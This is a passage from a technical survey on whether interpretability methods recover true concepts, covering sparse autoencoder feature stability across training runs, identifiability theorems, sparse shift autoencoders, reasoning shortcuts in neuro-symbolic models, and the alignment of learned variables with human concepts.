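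The theorem proves that a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes, but it doesn't show that training produces dictionaries like those constructed in the proof. The constructed vectors all lie in a space of only k dimensions, while a trained dictionary normally spans many more. The researchers' broader claim that different runs are likely to produce different dictionaries and codes therefore needs evidence from real training runs.

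### How well real runs agree

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of TopK autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed. They matched features between the two runs twice, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. With dictionaries of 32,768 vectors on a feedforward layer of Pythia-160M, the runs shared 42% of their features. With about 131,000 vectors on Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, the runs shared 30%.

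Even with nine seeds on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in no other run. Some of these features had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a description of it predicted well where it would be active, but the feature matched to it in another run pointed in an almost unrelated direction. Being able to name a feature is therefore weak evidence that another run would find it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a sparse autoencoder gives a useful decomposition of the representation rather than a universal list of the features the model uses.

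Song and colleagues are more hopeful, arguing that researchers can achieve high consistency and should report it routinely. With TopK, the average cosine between partners was 0.82 for dictionaries of 16,384 vectors trained on Pythia-160M and 0.79 for dictionaries of 65,536 vectors trained on Gemma-2-2B.

Part of the gap comes from how agreement was measured. An average cosine includes partial matches, while the share of pairs above 0.7 does not, and Paulo and Belrose also require the encoder vectors to match. But the distribution of cosines that Song and colleagues report for Pythia-160M implies that between about 54% and 83% of their pairs reach 0.7. This is still more than 42%, so their dictionaries probably did agree more closely.

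Different settings explain some of the remaining difference. Paulo and Belrose find that overlap falls as the dictionary grows and as k rises, and both of their dictionaries were larger than Song and colleagues' Pythia dictionary. Song and colleagues also chose the settings with the highest agreement between runs, which on Pythia-160M meant k = 20, the smallest of the six values they tried. Their figure is therefore close to a best case. It supports the claim that high consistency is attainable, but provides little evidence about a dictionary trained for some other purpose.

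The two studies also differ on which architecture is more stable. Paulo and Belrose find more overlap with an L1 penalty than with TopK, even at the same level of sparsity. Song and colleagues find the reverse, with 0.47 for the standard version on Pythia-160M. They point out that their standard dictionaries contained many rarely active features, which match poorly and lower the average. This may partly explain the difference, but the studies used different models, layers and amounts of training, so the cause is hard to isolate.

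In both sets of experiments, features that were active more often were more likely to reappear in another run, though Paulo and Belrose also found many frequently active features that other runs lacked. In the Pythia dictionaries of Song and colleagues, the average cosine similarity rose from 0.51 for the rarest features to 0.96 for the most common. An important but rare concept is therefore among the least likely to reappear in a second run. A language model rated the similarity of automatically generated descriptions at 8.3 out of 10 for closely matched features, compared with 1.7 for the worst-matched pairs.

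### Conditions under which two runs must agree

Song and colleagues adapt a classical theorem on sparse dictionaries. It requires that no two codes with at most k active vectors decode to the same point, a condition the fire engine dictionary fails. If two dictionaries meet this condition and both reconstruct a sufficiently varied dataset without error, they must be equal up to order and scale. The number of inputs in the theorem's dataset is k times the square of the number of ways to choose k vectors from the dictionary, or about 10¹³³ for the Pythia dictionary with k = 20. Fewer may suffice, but the theorem doesn't cover smaller datasets. Song and colleagues argue that TopK training encourages the theorem's conditions, but this doesn't guarantee that they are met.

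Nelson and colleagues replace these requirements with ones that refer only to combinations of vectors that actually occur, and they allow some reconstruction error. Their theorem compares two autoencoders trained on the same distribution, without assuming that the data come from a true dictionary. Both models must meet the following main conditions.

- Approximate isometry: the isometry inequality holds for the union of any two sets of active vectors that occur in the data.
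- Richness: for every dictionary vector, two of the sets that occur have only that vector in common. For every pair of vectors, some set contains the first, some set contains the second, and these sets do not overlap.
- Diversity: within each set, the coefficients vary enough to fill a region of positive volume in k dimensions.
- Low error: the reconstruction error stays below a small bound on almost every input.

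The representations must also be bounded, and each code must be the best one for its active vectors. The theorem then guarantees that the two dictionaries and their codes agree approximately, up to the order and signs of the vectors. The difference between them goes to zero as the reconstruction error does.

The idea of the proof is easiest to see in three dimensions. Suppose some inputs combine red with shiny, and others combine red with large. Each group lies on a plane through the origin, and the two planes cross along the line for red. Another model that reconstructs each group with two active vectors must have nearly the same planes, so its planes cross along nearly the same line. The richness condition provides two such groups for every dictionary vector. The isometry condition prevents the planes from being almost parallel, because if they were, a small change in either plane could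 move the line a lot.

After the paper was accepted, Nelson and colleagues formalised the argument in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, with help from the AI model GPT-6 Astra. They found that their original diversity condition was too weak. It guaranteed varied codes in one model, but the proof needs those codes to come from inputs that also share a set of active vectors in the other model. The list above gives the corrected condition.

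The argument does not seem to require that both dictionaries be trained. If the network had a true dictionary of the same size that met all the conditions, it could replace one of them, and the remaining trained dictionary would have to match it. This fails in the thunder and lightning example. A dictionary with "thunderstorm" can satisfy the richness condition, but the true dictionary can't, because its vector for thunder is never active without its vector for lightning. Nobody can check these conditions for an unknown dictionary, and Nelson and colleagues do not claim to recover the true one.

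The theorem also requires a much smaller error than the paper's trained models achieve. With k = 40 and inputs scaled to length 1, the error must be less than 2% of an input's length, even if everything else is ideal. On Pythia-160M, the trained models' typical error was about 40%. The theorem gives a reason to expect that better isometry and lower error will help, but it does not cover those models.

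### What the modified autoencoder gains

Nelson and colleagues change the TopK autoencoder in three steps. First, they allow negative entries and keep the k entries with the largest absolute values, so that one vector can represent two opposite directions. Then they penalize active vectors that depart from isometry. Finally, they replace the encoder with one that refines its code in five rounds.

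They trained dictionaries of 4,096 vectors with k = 40 and measured how closely two runs agreed on the dictionary and the codes. Code overlap is the number of vectors active in both runs divided by the number active in either. The table gives the results on Pythia-160M.

| Version | Squared error | Code overlap | Average cosine of dictionary vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.40 | 0.81 |
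| Negative entries allowed | 0.177 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| Isometry penalty added | 0.179 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Five-round encoder added | 0.148 | 0.38 | 0.80 |

An overlap of 0.40 means the runs share about 23 of the 40 active vectors, so the codes differ more than the dictionary scores suggest. Allowing negative entries raises the number shared to about 31. The isometry penalty then lowers the overlap, but on DINOv2, an image model, it raises the overlap from 0.52 to 0.59. The version with the lowest error is the least stable on both models. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to optimisation difficulties, since the five-round encoder can represent good codes.

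On artificial data it did almost exactly that, with a code overlap of 0.997, compared with 0.11 for plain TopK. But the comparison favoured the modified versions, because the true codes had both positive and negative entries, which plain TopK cannot represent with a dictionary of the same size.

Better agreement between runs did not make the features better at detecting labelled concepts either. On a standard benchmark, all four versions scored between 0.906 and 0.909 on this task, and plain TopK scored highest.

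### Recovering features that are assumed to exist

To prove that a method recovers the true features, we have to assume how those features produce the representation. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) assume that the features are independent and identically distributed, that each is zero with probability S and positive otherwise, and that a matrix P with fewer rows than columns mixes them linearly into the representation. They study a simplified autoencoder that has no b and uses the same weights to encode and decode.

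For certain regular arrangements of the columns of P, they show that an optimal autoencoder has the true columns as its dictionary, but its codes can still be wrong. In one of their examples, the columns are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), which we might call red, large and small. Features with values 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8 produce the representation (0.5, 0.2), because large and small partly cancel. The encoder returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so large, the strongest feature, appears weaker than red, and small appears to be absent. No encoder could reliably do better on this input, because the values 0.5, 0.2 and 0 produce the same representation.

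The problem disappears as S approaches 1, when features almost never overlap. Cui and colleagues prove that the optimal autoencoder then recovers every feature, provided no two columns of P have a positive inner product. Under this condition, when only one feature is active, the encoder's output for every other feature is zero or negative, and the activation function sets it to zero. If the dictionary has exactly as many vectors as there are features, this solution is unique up to the order of the vectors.

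This is a severe condition. With 10,000 features that are each active in one input out of a thousand, an average input has ten active features, and only about one input in 2,000 has fewer than two. For less sparse data, Cui and colleagues propose a loss that gives less weight to entries of the representation that mix more features. The theorem also does not cover more capable encoders, such as one with a negative bias, which would suppress weak interference between features.

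Chen and colleagues base their training algorithm on such biases. They assume that there may be more features than dimensions, and that each representation combines at most s features, so several can be active at once. The features have non-negative weights because the opposite of a feature would often be a different concept.

Their algorithm gives each entry of the code a target frequency. If an entry is active too often, the algorithm lowers its bias so that the entry responds only to inputs with a large component along its weight vector. Those inputs are more likely to contain one particular feature, and training then moves the weight vector towards that feature. If an entry is almost never active, the algorithm raises its bias so that the entry can learn again. Under further conditions on the data, Chen and colleagues prove that this procedure recovers all the true features. Their theorem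 has an advantage over the others because its proof follows the training process and so does not assume an ideal learner.

The proof covers a simplified version with plain bias adaptation. For language models, the method divides the code's entries into groups with different target frequencies, such as 10% and 5%, to capture both common and rare features. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the paper reports that this version found more consistent features across seeds than TopK, with a similar balance between error and sparsity. Qwen's true features are unknown, so this is evidence only of agreement between runs.

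### Training on differences

Another approach changes the data so that fewer concepts have to be recovered at once. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) trains on the difference between the representations of two texts. It assumes that x = Ac, where c lists the values of all the concepts and A is an unknown matrix. For a second text with concepts c′, the difference is

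x′ − x = A(c′ − c)

Any concept with the same value in both texts cancels out of the difference between them. If only a limited set of concepts ever changes within a pair, the other columns of A drop out, and the remaining ones can be linearly independent even when A has more columns than rows. In the earlier example, if pairs differ only in red and shiny, a difference of (2, 1) can only mean 2 more red and 1 more shiny.

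The autoencoder learns a linear encoder and decoder for these differences, with one code entry for each concept that can change. It must reconstruct the differences while keeping the average number of non-zero entries no higher than the true average number of changed concepts. The theorem requires that the columns for the changing concepts be linearly independent, that the changes span all of their dimensions, and that the sizes of the changes have a continuous distribution. For each concept, the pairs in which it stays fixed must also together include changes in every other concept. This is the structural diversity requirement, with pairs in place of classes and "stays fixed" in place of "is absent".

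Under these conditions, the autoencoder recovers the change in each concept up to order and scale. Reconstruction alone determines the changes only up to an invertible linear map, and the sparsity limit rules out maps that mix concepts. Suppose a third of the pairs differ only in the language of a word, a third only in its gender, and a third in both. The true code has (1 + 1 + 2)/3 = 1.33 non-zero entries on average. Replacing language and gender with their sum and difference makes both entries non-zero in every pair, which raises the average to 2. Replacing only language with the sum raises it to 1.67, and both averages exceed the limit.

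If language changed in every pair and gender in only half of them, the true average would be 1.5. Replacing language by the sum of language and gender would also give 1.5, so the learned variable for language could contain gender. The condition excludes this case because no pair changes gender while language stays fixed. With three concepts, the condition holds if any two of them change together in some of the data, even if no pair differs in a single concept.

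The theorem also yields steering vectors. Each column of the decoder is the direction in which the representation moves when one concept changes, so if the linear assumption holds, adding that column to a representation changes only that concept. The atoms of Rajendran and colleagues can be used to read a concept, but they don't specify how to change it.

Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues suggest that pairs are easy to obtain, since one can sample any two texts from a dataset. This works only if the dataset is narrow. Two random sentences from an encyclopaedia can differ in almost any concept, so the number of changing concepts would again exceed the number of dimensions, and the columns could not be independent.

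The table compares the method's MCC on Gemma-2-2B with that of a TopK autoencoder and that of a linear probe trained on labels.

| Dataset | Sparse shift | TopK | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language of single words | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.90 |
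| Biographies | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.97 |

The correlated dataset gives the clearest support for the theorem. The language dataset is a weaker test because only one concept changes, so there are no concepts to separate and the score mainly measures how linear the change is. On the four real datasets, the gains over TopK range from small to large, and the results for the biographies vary widely between runs (a standard deviation of about 0.2). The probe scores higher on all four.

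The language-model experiments also depart from the theorem. Nobody knows how many concepts change in real text, so the code had as many entries as the representation. In a separate test, making the code larger than the number of changing concepts lowered the MCC substantially, although steering became more accurate. To steer the gender of pronouns in generated text, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues chose the column that correlated most strongly with gender labels.

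## Concepts learned from labels and rules

Most of the methods so far require someone to name the recovered variables afterwards. A designer can instead fix the concepts in advance. For example, the designer of a driving system might name two concepts, "pedestrian" and "red light", and write the rule that the car must stop if either is present. The training data are dashcam pictures labelled only "stop" or "go", so the concepts are still latent variables, and the learner has to recover them from the labels and the rule.

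Such a model has a concept extractor and an inference layer. The concept extractor, usually a neural network, computes the probability of each concept from the input. The inference layer predicts the label from these concepts. In a concept bottleneck model, the inference layer is usually a simple learned function, such as a linear one. Some of these models also train on labelled concepts, but concept labels are expensive to collect. In a neuro-symbolic model, the inference layer applies logical rules, which the designer often supplies.

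DeepProbLog, a neuro-symbolic system, computes the probability of a label by adding up the probabilities of the concept combinations that produce it under the rule. Suppose the extractor gives "red light" a probability of 0.9 and "pedestrian" an independent probability of 0.2. The probability of at least one, and therefore of "stop", is 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92. Training raises the probability of the correct label, but swapping the two concepts would also give 0.92, so the training objective does not penalize the swap.

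*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) defines a reasoning shortcut as a case where a model predicts the labels accurately and consistently with the rule but gets the concepts wrong. In one of its examples, a model for a self-driving car mistakes pedestrians for red lights, but the car still stops whenever it should. The error becomes dangerous if the rule changes to let the car pass a red light in an emergency when there are no pedestrians. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) gave the first systematic analysis of such shortcuts. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) distinguishes a second kind, in which a model satisfies a rule trivially. For instance, a model that never detects a car cannot violate the rule that every car has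 wheels.

### XOR and AND

In one example, two pictures each show a handwritten 0 or 1, and the same network classifies each one separately as 0 or 1. If the network always classifies pictures of the same digit the same way, there are four possible maps from the true digit to the learned one. The XOR rule labels the pair 1 when the digits differ, and the AND rule labels it 1 when both digits are 1.

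| Map | 0 is read as | 1 is read as | Fits XOR | Fits AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 0 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Flip | 1 | 0 | Yes | No, (0, 0) gets label 1 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | No, (0, 1) gets label 0 | No, (1, 1) gets label 0 |
| Always 1 | 1 | 1 | No, (0, 1) gets label 0 | No, (0, 0) gets label 1 |

Flipping both digits does not change whether they differ, so under XOR no number of labelled pairs can distinguish the flip from the intended map. Under AND, two labelled pairs rule out all three wrong maps. The pair (1, 1) shows that 1 must be read as 1, and (0, 0) then shows that 0 must be read as 0. A real network needs many more pictures to learn to recognise the digits.

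The data must still contain the right combinations. If (1, 1) never occurs, every AND label is 0, and "always 0" fits. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues give a similar example with addition, where the only training pairs are 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A network that reads 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6 gets both sums right. Pairs of equal digits would prevent this, because a + a = 2a determines the reading of each digit a.

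The result also depends on the network processing each picture separately. If it processes both pictures together, it can map each pair of true digits to any pair of learned digits. Under XOR, each of the four true pairs can map to either of two pairs with the same label, so 2⁴ = 16 maps fit the labels. Under AND, (1, 1) is fixed, but each of the other three pairs can map to any of those three, so 3³ = 27 maps fit and AND becomes the more ambiguous rule. The driving system has this problem because its network processes the whole scene at once and its "either" rule also leaves 27 maps.

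### Learning the rule as well

*Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato et al., 2025) studies models that learn both the concepts and the rule that predicts labels from them. The map α takes the true concepts to the learned ones, and the learned rule β takes the learned concepts to labels. A model has the intended semantics if α only reorders the concepts and renames the values of each, and β undoes these changes before applying the true rule. Any other model that fits the labels perfectly is a joint reasoning shortcut.

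The flip is no longer a shortcut by this definition. Under AND, a model can swap 0 and 1 in every digit it reads and learn the rule "both are 0". It then has the right concepts under different names and labels every pair correctly. This is also true of the flip under XOR, where the rule does not have to change. In both cases, someone still has to find out which learned value means 1.

The theorem has three assumptions.

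- The input determines the true concepts, so no picture is ambiguous.
- The true concepts determine the label.
- The inference layer is "extremal": splitting the probability between two combinations of concepts with different labels never makes the model more confident in a label than choosing one of the combinations would. Otherwise, a model might carry extra information in the probabilities themselves, a problem known as concept leakage.

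Bortolotti and colleagues then count the deterministic joint shortcuts, in which α and β each give a single output for every input. If there are none, every model that meets the third assumption and fits the labels as well as possible has the intended semantics. The proof treats an uncertain α as a weighted average of deterministic maps. If one of these maps leads to the wrong label for some input, an extremal inference layer cannot give that input's correct label a probability of 1, so the model does not fit perfectly. DeepProbLog satisfies the third assumption because its label probabilities are weighted averages, but a linear layer followed by a softmax does not always satisfy it.

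The condition of having no deterministic shortcuts always fails with two binary concepts and an unrestricted extractor. The extractor could output the first concept correctly but replace the second with "whether the two differ", and the learned rule could still give the correct labels. There are 24 one-to-one ways to recode the four combinations of values, and each has a matching rule that gives the correct labels. Only eight of the 24 amount to reordering the concepts and relabelling their values. The theorem is therefore useful only when something restricts the extractor, such as using the same network to read each digit from its own picture. Bortolotti and colleagues process objects separately in all their experiments.

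### Correct labels with the wrong concepts

Their experiments include two tasks, each with 42,000 training pairs of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. In the first task, the label is the sum of the two digits. In the second, it is only whether the sum is odd or even.

The sum task has no shortcuts. Even if the model learns the rule, it cannot read two different digits as the same digit, because adding the same third digit to each gives different sums. The parity task has many shortcuts when the true rule is supplied, because the model can read each digit as any of the five digits with the same parity, or read every digit as any of the five with the opposite parity. That gives 2 × 5¹⁰ maps, or about 20 million.

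Learning the rule allows more shortcuts. In a small version of the parity task, Bortolotti and colleagues count 63 shortcuts when the rule is supplied and about 111,000 when it is learned, but most of the extra ones differ only in what the rule does with digits that the extractor never outputs. Without these, there are about 127, or twice as many as with the rule supplied. This ratio rises with the number of digits, to about 16 in the largest version they counted.

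The third task uses Clevr, a set of computer-generated scenes, with two to four objects per scene. Logical rules define three classes, such as scenes with a large cube and a large cylinder. The table gives F1 scores, where 1 means no errors. Bortolotti and colleagues matched the learned values to the true ones before scoring the concepts, so a model that only renamed the digits would not lose points. Deep Symbolic Learning learns the rule as a truth table, and the version here uses probabilistic logic.

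| Model | Sum: labels | Sum: concepts | Parity: labels | Parity: concepts | Clevr: labels | Clevr: concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, rule supplied | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.25 |
| Concept bottleneck, rule learned | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| Deep Symbolic Learning, rule learned | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.99 | 0.22 |

DeepProbLog gives the clearest results because it had the correct rule in both digit tasks. When the rule changed from sum to parity, its concept score fell from 0.99 to 0.43, while its label score stayed about the same. On the parity task, Deep Symbolic Learning identified only 22% of the digits correctly, about what one would expect if it used two of the ten possible values, one for even digits and one for odd. Bortolotti and colleagues attribute this merging of digits to simplicity bias, a tendency of training to find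 simpler solutions than the intended one.

The absence of shortcuts did not guarantee recovery in practice. The concept bottleneck's good result on the sum task depended on a small entropy term in its training objective. Without this term, its label score was still 0.98, but its concept score fell to 0.74 and its learned rule's score to 0.37. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since the inference layer may not be extremal and training may not have reached the optimum.

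In another experiment, the training set left out all pairs with an even digit first and an odd digit second. A model can then map even digits to 0 and odd digits to 1 and subtract the second value from the first, which gives the correct label for every remaining pair. On the missing pairs, the subtraction gives −1 instead of 1. A concept bottleneck trained without concept labels scored 0.99 on the kinds of pairs it had seen and 0.01 on the missing ones.

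### Checking rules before training

In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) ask whether one can tell in advance that a set of rules determines the concepts. They represent the network by a list of outputs, such as one for each true digit, and consider the possible mappings from these outputs to concept values. The rules constrain the mapping, and any unintended mapping that satisfies them is a shortcut. The theory mostly covers one-to-one mappings.

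A set of constraints is called discriminative if swapping two concept values never turns one valid mapping into another. AND is discriminative, but XOR is not, because swapping 0 and 1 in both inputs leaves its output unchanged. The condition is necessary for the intended mapping to be the only valid one, since any swap that still satisfied the constraints would give a second. With only two values, it is also sufficient, because the swapped mapping is the only one-to-one alternative.

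The test is not sufficient when there are three values. Suppose each of three outputs must have a value one higher than the output before it, with 0 following 2. The intended mapping is (0, 1, 2), but (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) also satisfy the constraints. Swapping any two values breaks a constraint, so the test detects no problem, but shifting all three values by one step gives another valid mapping. A concept label for any one output would rule out both shortcuts.

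Another of their examples has four outputs, n₀ to n₃, with the intended values 0, 1, 2 and 3. The constraints are n₀ + n₃ = 3 and n₁ + n₂ = 3. Either constraint can use the pair {0, 3}, leaving {1, 2} for the other, and each pair can go in either order, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 one-to-one mappings. If outputs may share values, each constraint has four solutions regardless of the other, which gives 16 mappings. Labelling n₁ as 1 forces n₂ to be 2 and leaves two one-to-one mappings, (0, 1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2, 0). Labelling n₀ as well leaves only the correct one. In general, ruling out k shortcuts when each concept has r possible values takes at least log_r(k + 1) labels, rounded up, which is also two here.

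Checking that a set of constraints has no shortcuts is coNP-complete. A given shortcut is quick to verify by testing it against the constraints, but every known method that always works for proving there are none can take time exponential in the number of outputs. Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, which is thought to be harder, and finding the smallest set of labels that removes them all is NP-hard when the labels must come from a given list.

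Takemura and colleagues searched for shortcuts in eight benchmark tasks, using a logic solver that stopped after 10,000 mappings. Each search took about half a second or less, even with 21 outputs. But both tasks with 21 outputs had at least 10,000 shortcuts, so the solver could stop early, and these times don't show that verification is easy for large tasks. The two tasks that the solver proved free of one-to-one shortcuts had only four and five outputs. For the tasks that did not use MNIST, the constraints came from a few artificial examples, so a full training set might allow fewer shortcuts.

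### What the remedies remove

The parity task with the rule supplied illustrates how much each remedy could help in theory. The counts in the table follow from the rule, assuming one network reads each digit separately.

| Addition to the parity task | Maps that still fit |
|---|---|
| None | 19,531,250 |
| Concept labels for one digit, such as 0 | 1,953,125 |
| Reconstruction of the picture | 28,800 |
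| Concept labels for all ten digits | 1 |
| A second task whose label is the sum | 1 |

Concept labels exclude every map that disagrees with them. In Bortolotti and colleagues' experiments on the parity task, the labels improved both the concepts and the learned rule. A few labels may be enough if the network treats similar pictures alike. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) compares inputs with labelled prototypes and reports large gains from one labelled example per concept. Adding the method to DeepProbLog raised the concept F1 score from 4% to 96% on MNIST-EvenOdd, a digit task, and from 25% to 94% on Kand-Logic, a task with patterns of simple shapes. The paper's theoretical argument relies on the assumption that the network's representations form clusters that correspond to the concepts.

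Other tasks need many more labels. Takemura and colleagues tested a greedy procedure that finds a shortcut, labels one output the shortcut gets wrong, and repeats. It needed one or two labels for the MNIST tasks, but all 21 for a driving task with 21 outputs. For another driving task, also with 21 outputs, they report that the procedure did not succeed within 100 rounds, and they connect this with the NP-hardness of finding the smallest repair. This is puzzling, because each round labels a new output, so only the intended mapping should remain after 21 rounds.

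Concept labels also do not determine a learned rule. In the experiment with the missing pairs, labelling all the concepts raised the label score on those pairs from 0.01 to only 0.40. Training the inference layer on true concepts and their labels, without concept labels for the pictures, left the score at 0.01. Combining the two methods raised it to 0.97, although the learned rule still scored only 0.69 on the missing combinations when given the true concepts.

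Training on several tasks that share concepts has the same effect as training on one task that combines all their rules. For example, flipping both concepts preserves XOR but changes AND, so training on both tasks rules out the flip. The benefit depends on the tasks, since adding a second parity rule might exclude nothing more. When the model also learns the rules, even an unlimited number of tasks may not rule out any one-to-one recoding of the combined concepts, unless the architecture separates the concepts. It can also be difficult to collect enough different tasks that share the same concepts.

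Reconstruction requires the model to rebuild the picture from its concepts and extra variables for details such as handwriting style. In the ideal case, this prevents the model from merging different digits, but it still allows one-to-one maps such as the flip. On the parity task with a learned rule, that should be enough, because a one-to-one reading of the digits only renames them. Bortolotti and colleagues nevertheless found that reconstruction improved neither the concepts nor the rule, possibly because the style variables carried the digit's identity. The theory excludes this by assuming that the model keeps style and concepts separate. Marconato and Teso had already discussed the limitations of both reconstruction and concept labels in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023).

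Entropy maximisation encourages the model to use all its concept values, and contrastive learning encourages it to give altered copies of a picture the same concepts. These two methods also failed to improve the concept or rule scores, even when combined with reconstruction. Models trained with contrastive learning merged digits less, but they still did not recover the right concepts.

Changing the rule is the most effective remedy in these experiments, as the comparison between sum and parity shows, but designers often cannot change it. If a car must stop for pedestrians and red lights, its designer cannot replace the traffic rules with ones that make the concepts easier to learn. More detailed labels can have a similar effect, for example if drivers record why they stopped as well as whether they did.

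If a shortcut remains, a model could at least express uncertainty about the concepts. Under XOR, when the label is 1, it should give equal probability to (0, 1) and (1, 0). *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (2025) shows that models that treat the concepts as independent cannot do this. If each digit has a probability of one half of being 1, independence gives all four pairs a probability of one quarter, so the correct label gets a probability of only one half. To fit the label, the model has to put all its probability on one of the two pairs, so its confidence is no evidence that the pair is correct.

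## When a recovered variable is the concept a person names

A learner can recover every variable that generated its data without recovering any that match a word people use. For example, biological processes in the tree make an apple look ripe. Few people could describe those processes, but anyone can see that the apple is red. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) uses this example to argue that learned variables explain a model to someone only if they match that person's own concepts. The paper models the person as a second observer of the same data.

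### Two observers of one picture

The framework has three groups of variables. The generative factors G produce the picture, like the latent variables z of the earlier sections. The machine representation M is what the network computes from the picture. The human vocabulary H contains the properties of the picture that a particular person notices and has names for. H can leave out some of what is in G. For example, a colour-blind person has no concept for some differences in wavelength that affect the picture. H can also include properties that are not in G, such as redness in the apple example.

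Alignment is easiest to define when the person's concepts are among the generative factors. In that case, the learned variables used for explanations are aligned with the concepts if they meet two conditions.

- Each variable depends on only one concept, apart from independent noise. If someone holds that concept fixed and forcibly changes every other factor, the variable does not change. Every concept has at least one such variable.
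- The average value of the variable always rises, or always falls, as the concept increases.

Marconato and colleagues motivate the conditions with a name-transfer game. A person has a knob for each concept and watches the learned variables. If turning the colour knob changes one variable and no other knob changes it, the person can name that variable "colour".

The second condition excludes scrambled codes. For example, a variable might equal 2 for small toys, 0 for medium ones and 1 for large ones. Someone with a lookup table could read size from it perfectly, but would see the variable fall and then rise as a toy was enlarged. For a concept that varies continuously over an interval, the condition often holds automatically, because a continuous invertible function on an interval must be increasing or decreasing. Recovering the latent variables up to reordering and a separate function of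 this kind for each one therefore gives alignment, provided that they are the person's concepts. Recovering discrete concepts up to a relabelling of their values does not give alignment, and recovery up to a linear map fails the first condition.

Predicting every concept accurately is a weaker requirement than alignment. Let colour c be 1 for red toys and 0 for others, let size s be 1 for large toys and 0 for small ones, and let the learned variable be m = c + 0.1s. Its four values are 0, 0.1, 1 and 1.1, so a threshold at 0.5 identifies every red toy. But m also changes with size, and a later layer of the network can recover the size from the first decimal place. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls a variable sufficient for a concept if it keeps all the information about that concept, and minimal if it keeps no other information. Here m is sufficient for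 colour but not minimal, and accuracy measures only sufficiency.

### Independent, grouped and causally linked concepts

In the simplest setting, each concept can change without affecting the others. Colour and shape may be correlated, as when a factory paints most of its balls red, but repainting a ball doesn't change its shape. The two conditions above apply directly here, and repainting the ball should change only the colour variable.

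The next setting allows concepts to mix within a group. Suppose a person describes a toy's position as 3 units across and 4 units up, while the network uses its distance from the origin, 5, and its angle, about 53 degrees. If the toy moves left until it is 0 units across, the distance becomes 4 and the angle 90 degrees. Both learned variables change, so the person can't call either one "across", but can call the pair "position". Alignment now requires each group of learned variables to depend on one group of concepts, through a map that is invertible and simple enough for the person to anticipate. Many people can probably anticipate polar coordinates, but they may not be able to anticipate an elaborate distortion of the plane, even if it loses no information. Marconato and colleagues say that this ability depends on a person's knowledge and cognitive limits, and that user studies can assess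 it, so this part of the definition is psychological rather than mathematical.

In the most general setting, concepts cause one another. For example, heating a piece of metal changes its colour. Suppose one learned variable gives the metal's temperature in Celsius, another the temperature in Fahrenheit, and a third the colour. Heating the metal from 20 °C to 800 °C changes the first variable from 20 to 800 and the second from 68 to 1,472. It also changes the third, because the metal glows. Painting the metal changes only the third. The representation reproduces the causal link even though no learned variable acts on another, because the effect passes through the metal and the picture. Marconato and colleagues prove that alignment between groups is enough to ensure this.

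Even when a recovered variable corresponds to a person's concept, the person may wrongly predict what happens when someone changes the representation itself. If the machine's causal model has no link from temperature to colour, raising its temperature variable leaves its colour variable unchanged, and a person who expects the metal to glow will be wrong. A stricter condition rules this out by requiring a change inside the machine to have the same effect as the corresponding change to the person's concepts. This matters for steering, which changes the representation rather than the picture.

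They recommend measuring alignment in the simplest setting by checking the two conditions separately. One test changes the concepts that a learned variable isn't meant to match and records how far that variable moves. Another uses rank correlation to check whether larger changes in a concept produce larger changes in the representation. They know of no existing measure that suits concepts that are grouped or causally linked.

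### Concept leakage

The variable m = c + 0.1s is an example of concept leakage, in which a variable named for one concept carries information about another. The journal version of *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* describes a variable for "red" that also responds to a few blue objects. If a classifier relies on this variable, the explanation for its decision about one of those blue objects will be that the object is red.

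*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from concepts visible in a biopsy, such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the concepts, so training may store that information in the variable for grade. If it does, a clinician who corrects the grade also changes the model's information about the spread.

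Marconato and colleagues define leakage as how much the named variables help predict a label that depends only on factors they should not carry. In their example, a network learns shape and size from pictures labelled with both, in which the shape is always at the centre. The shapes then move, and a classifier that sees only the shape and size variables predicts whether each one is nearer the top right or the bottom left corner. Leakage is the gain in average log-likelihood over the best classifier that sees no variables. If the two corners are equally common and the variables give a 75% chance of predicting the right corner for every picture, the leakage is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 bits.

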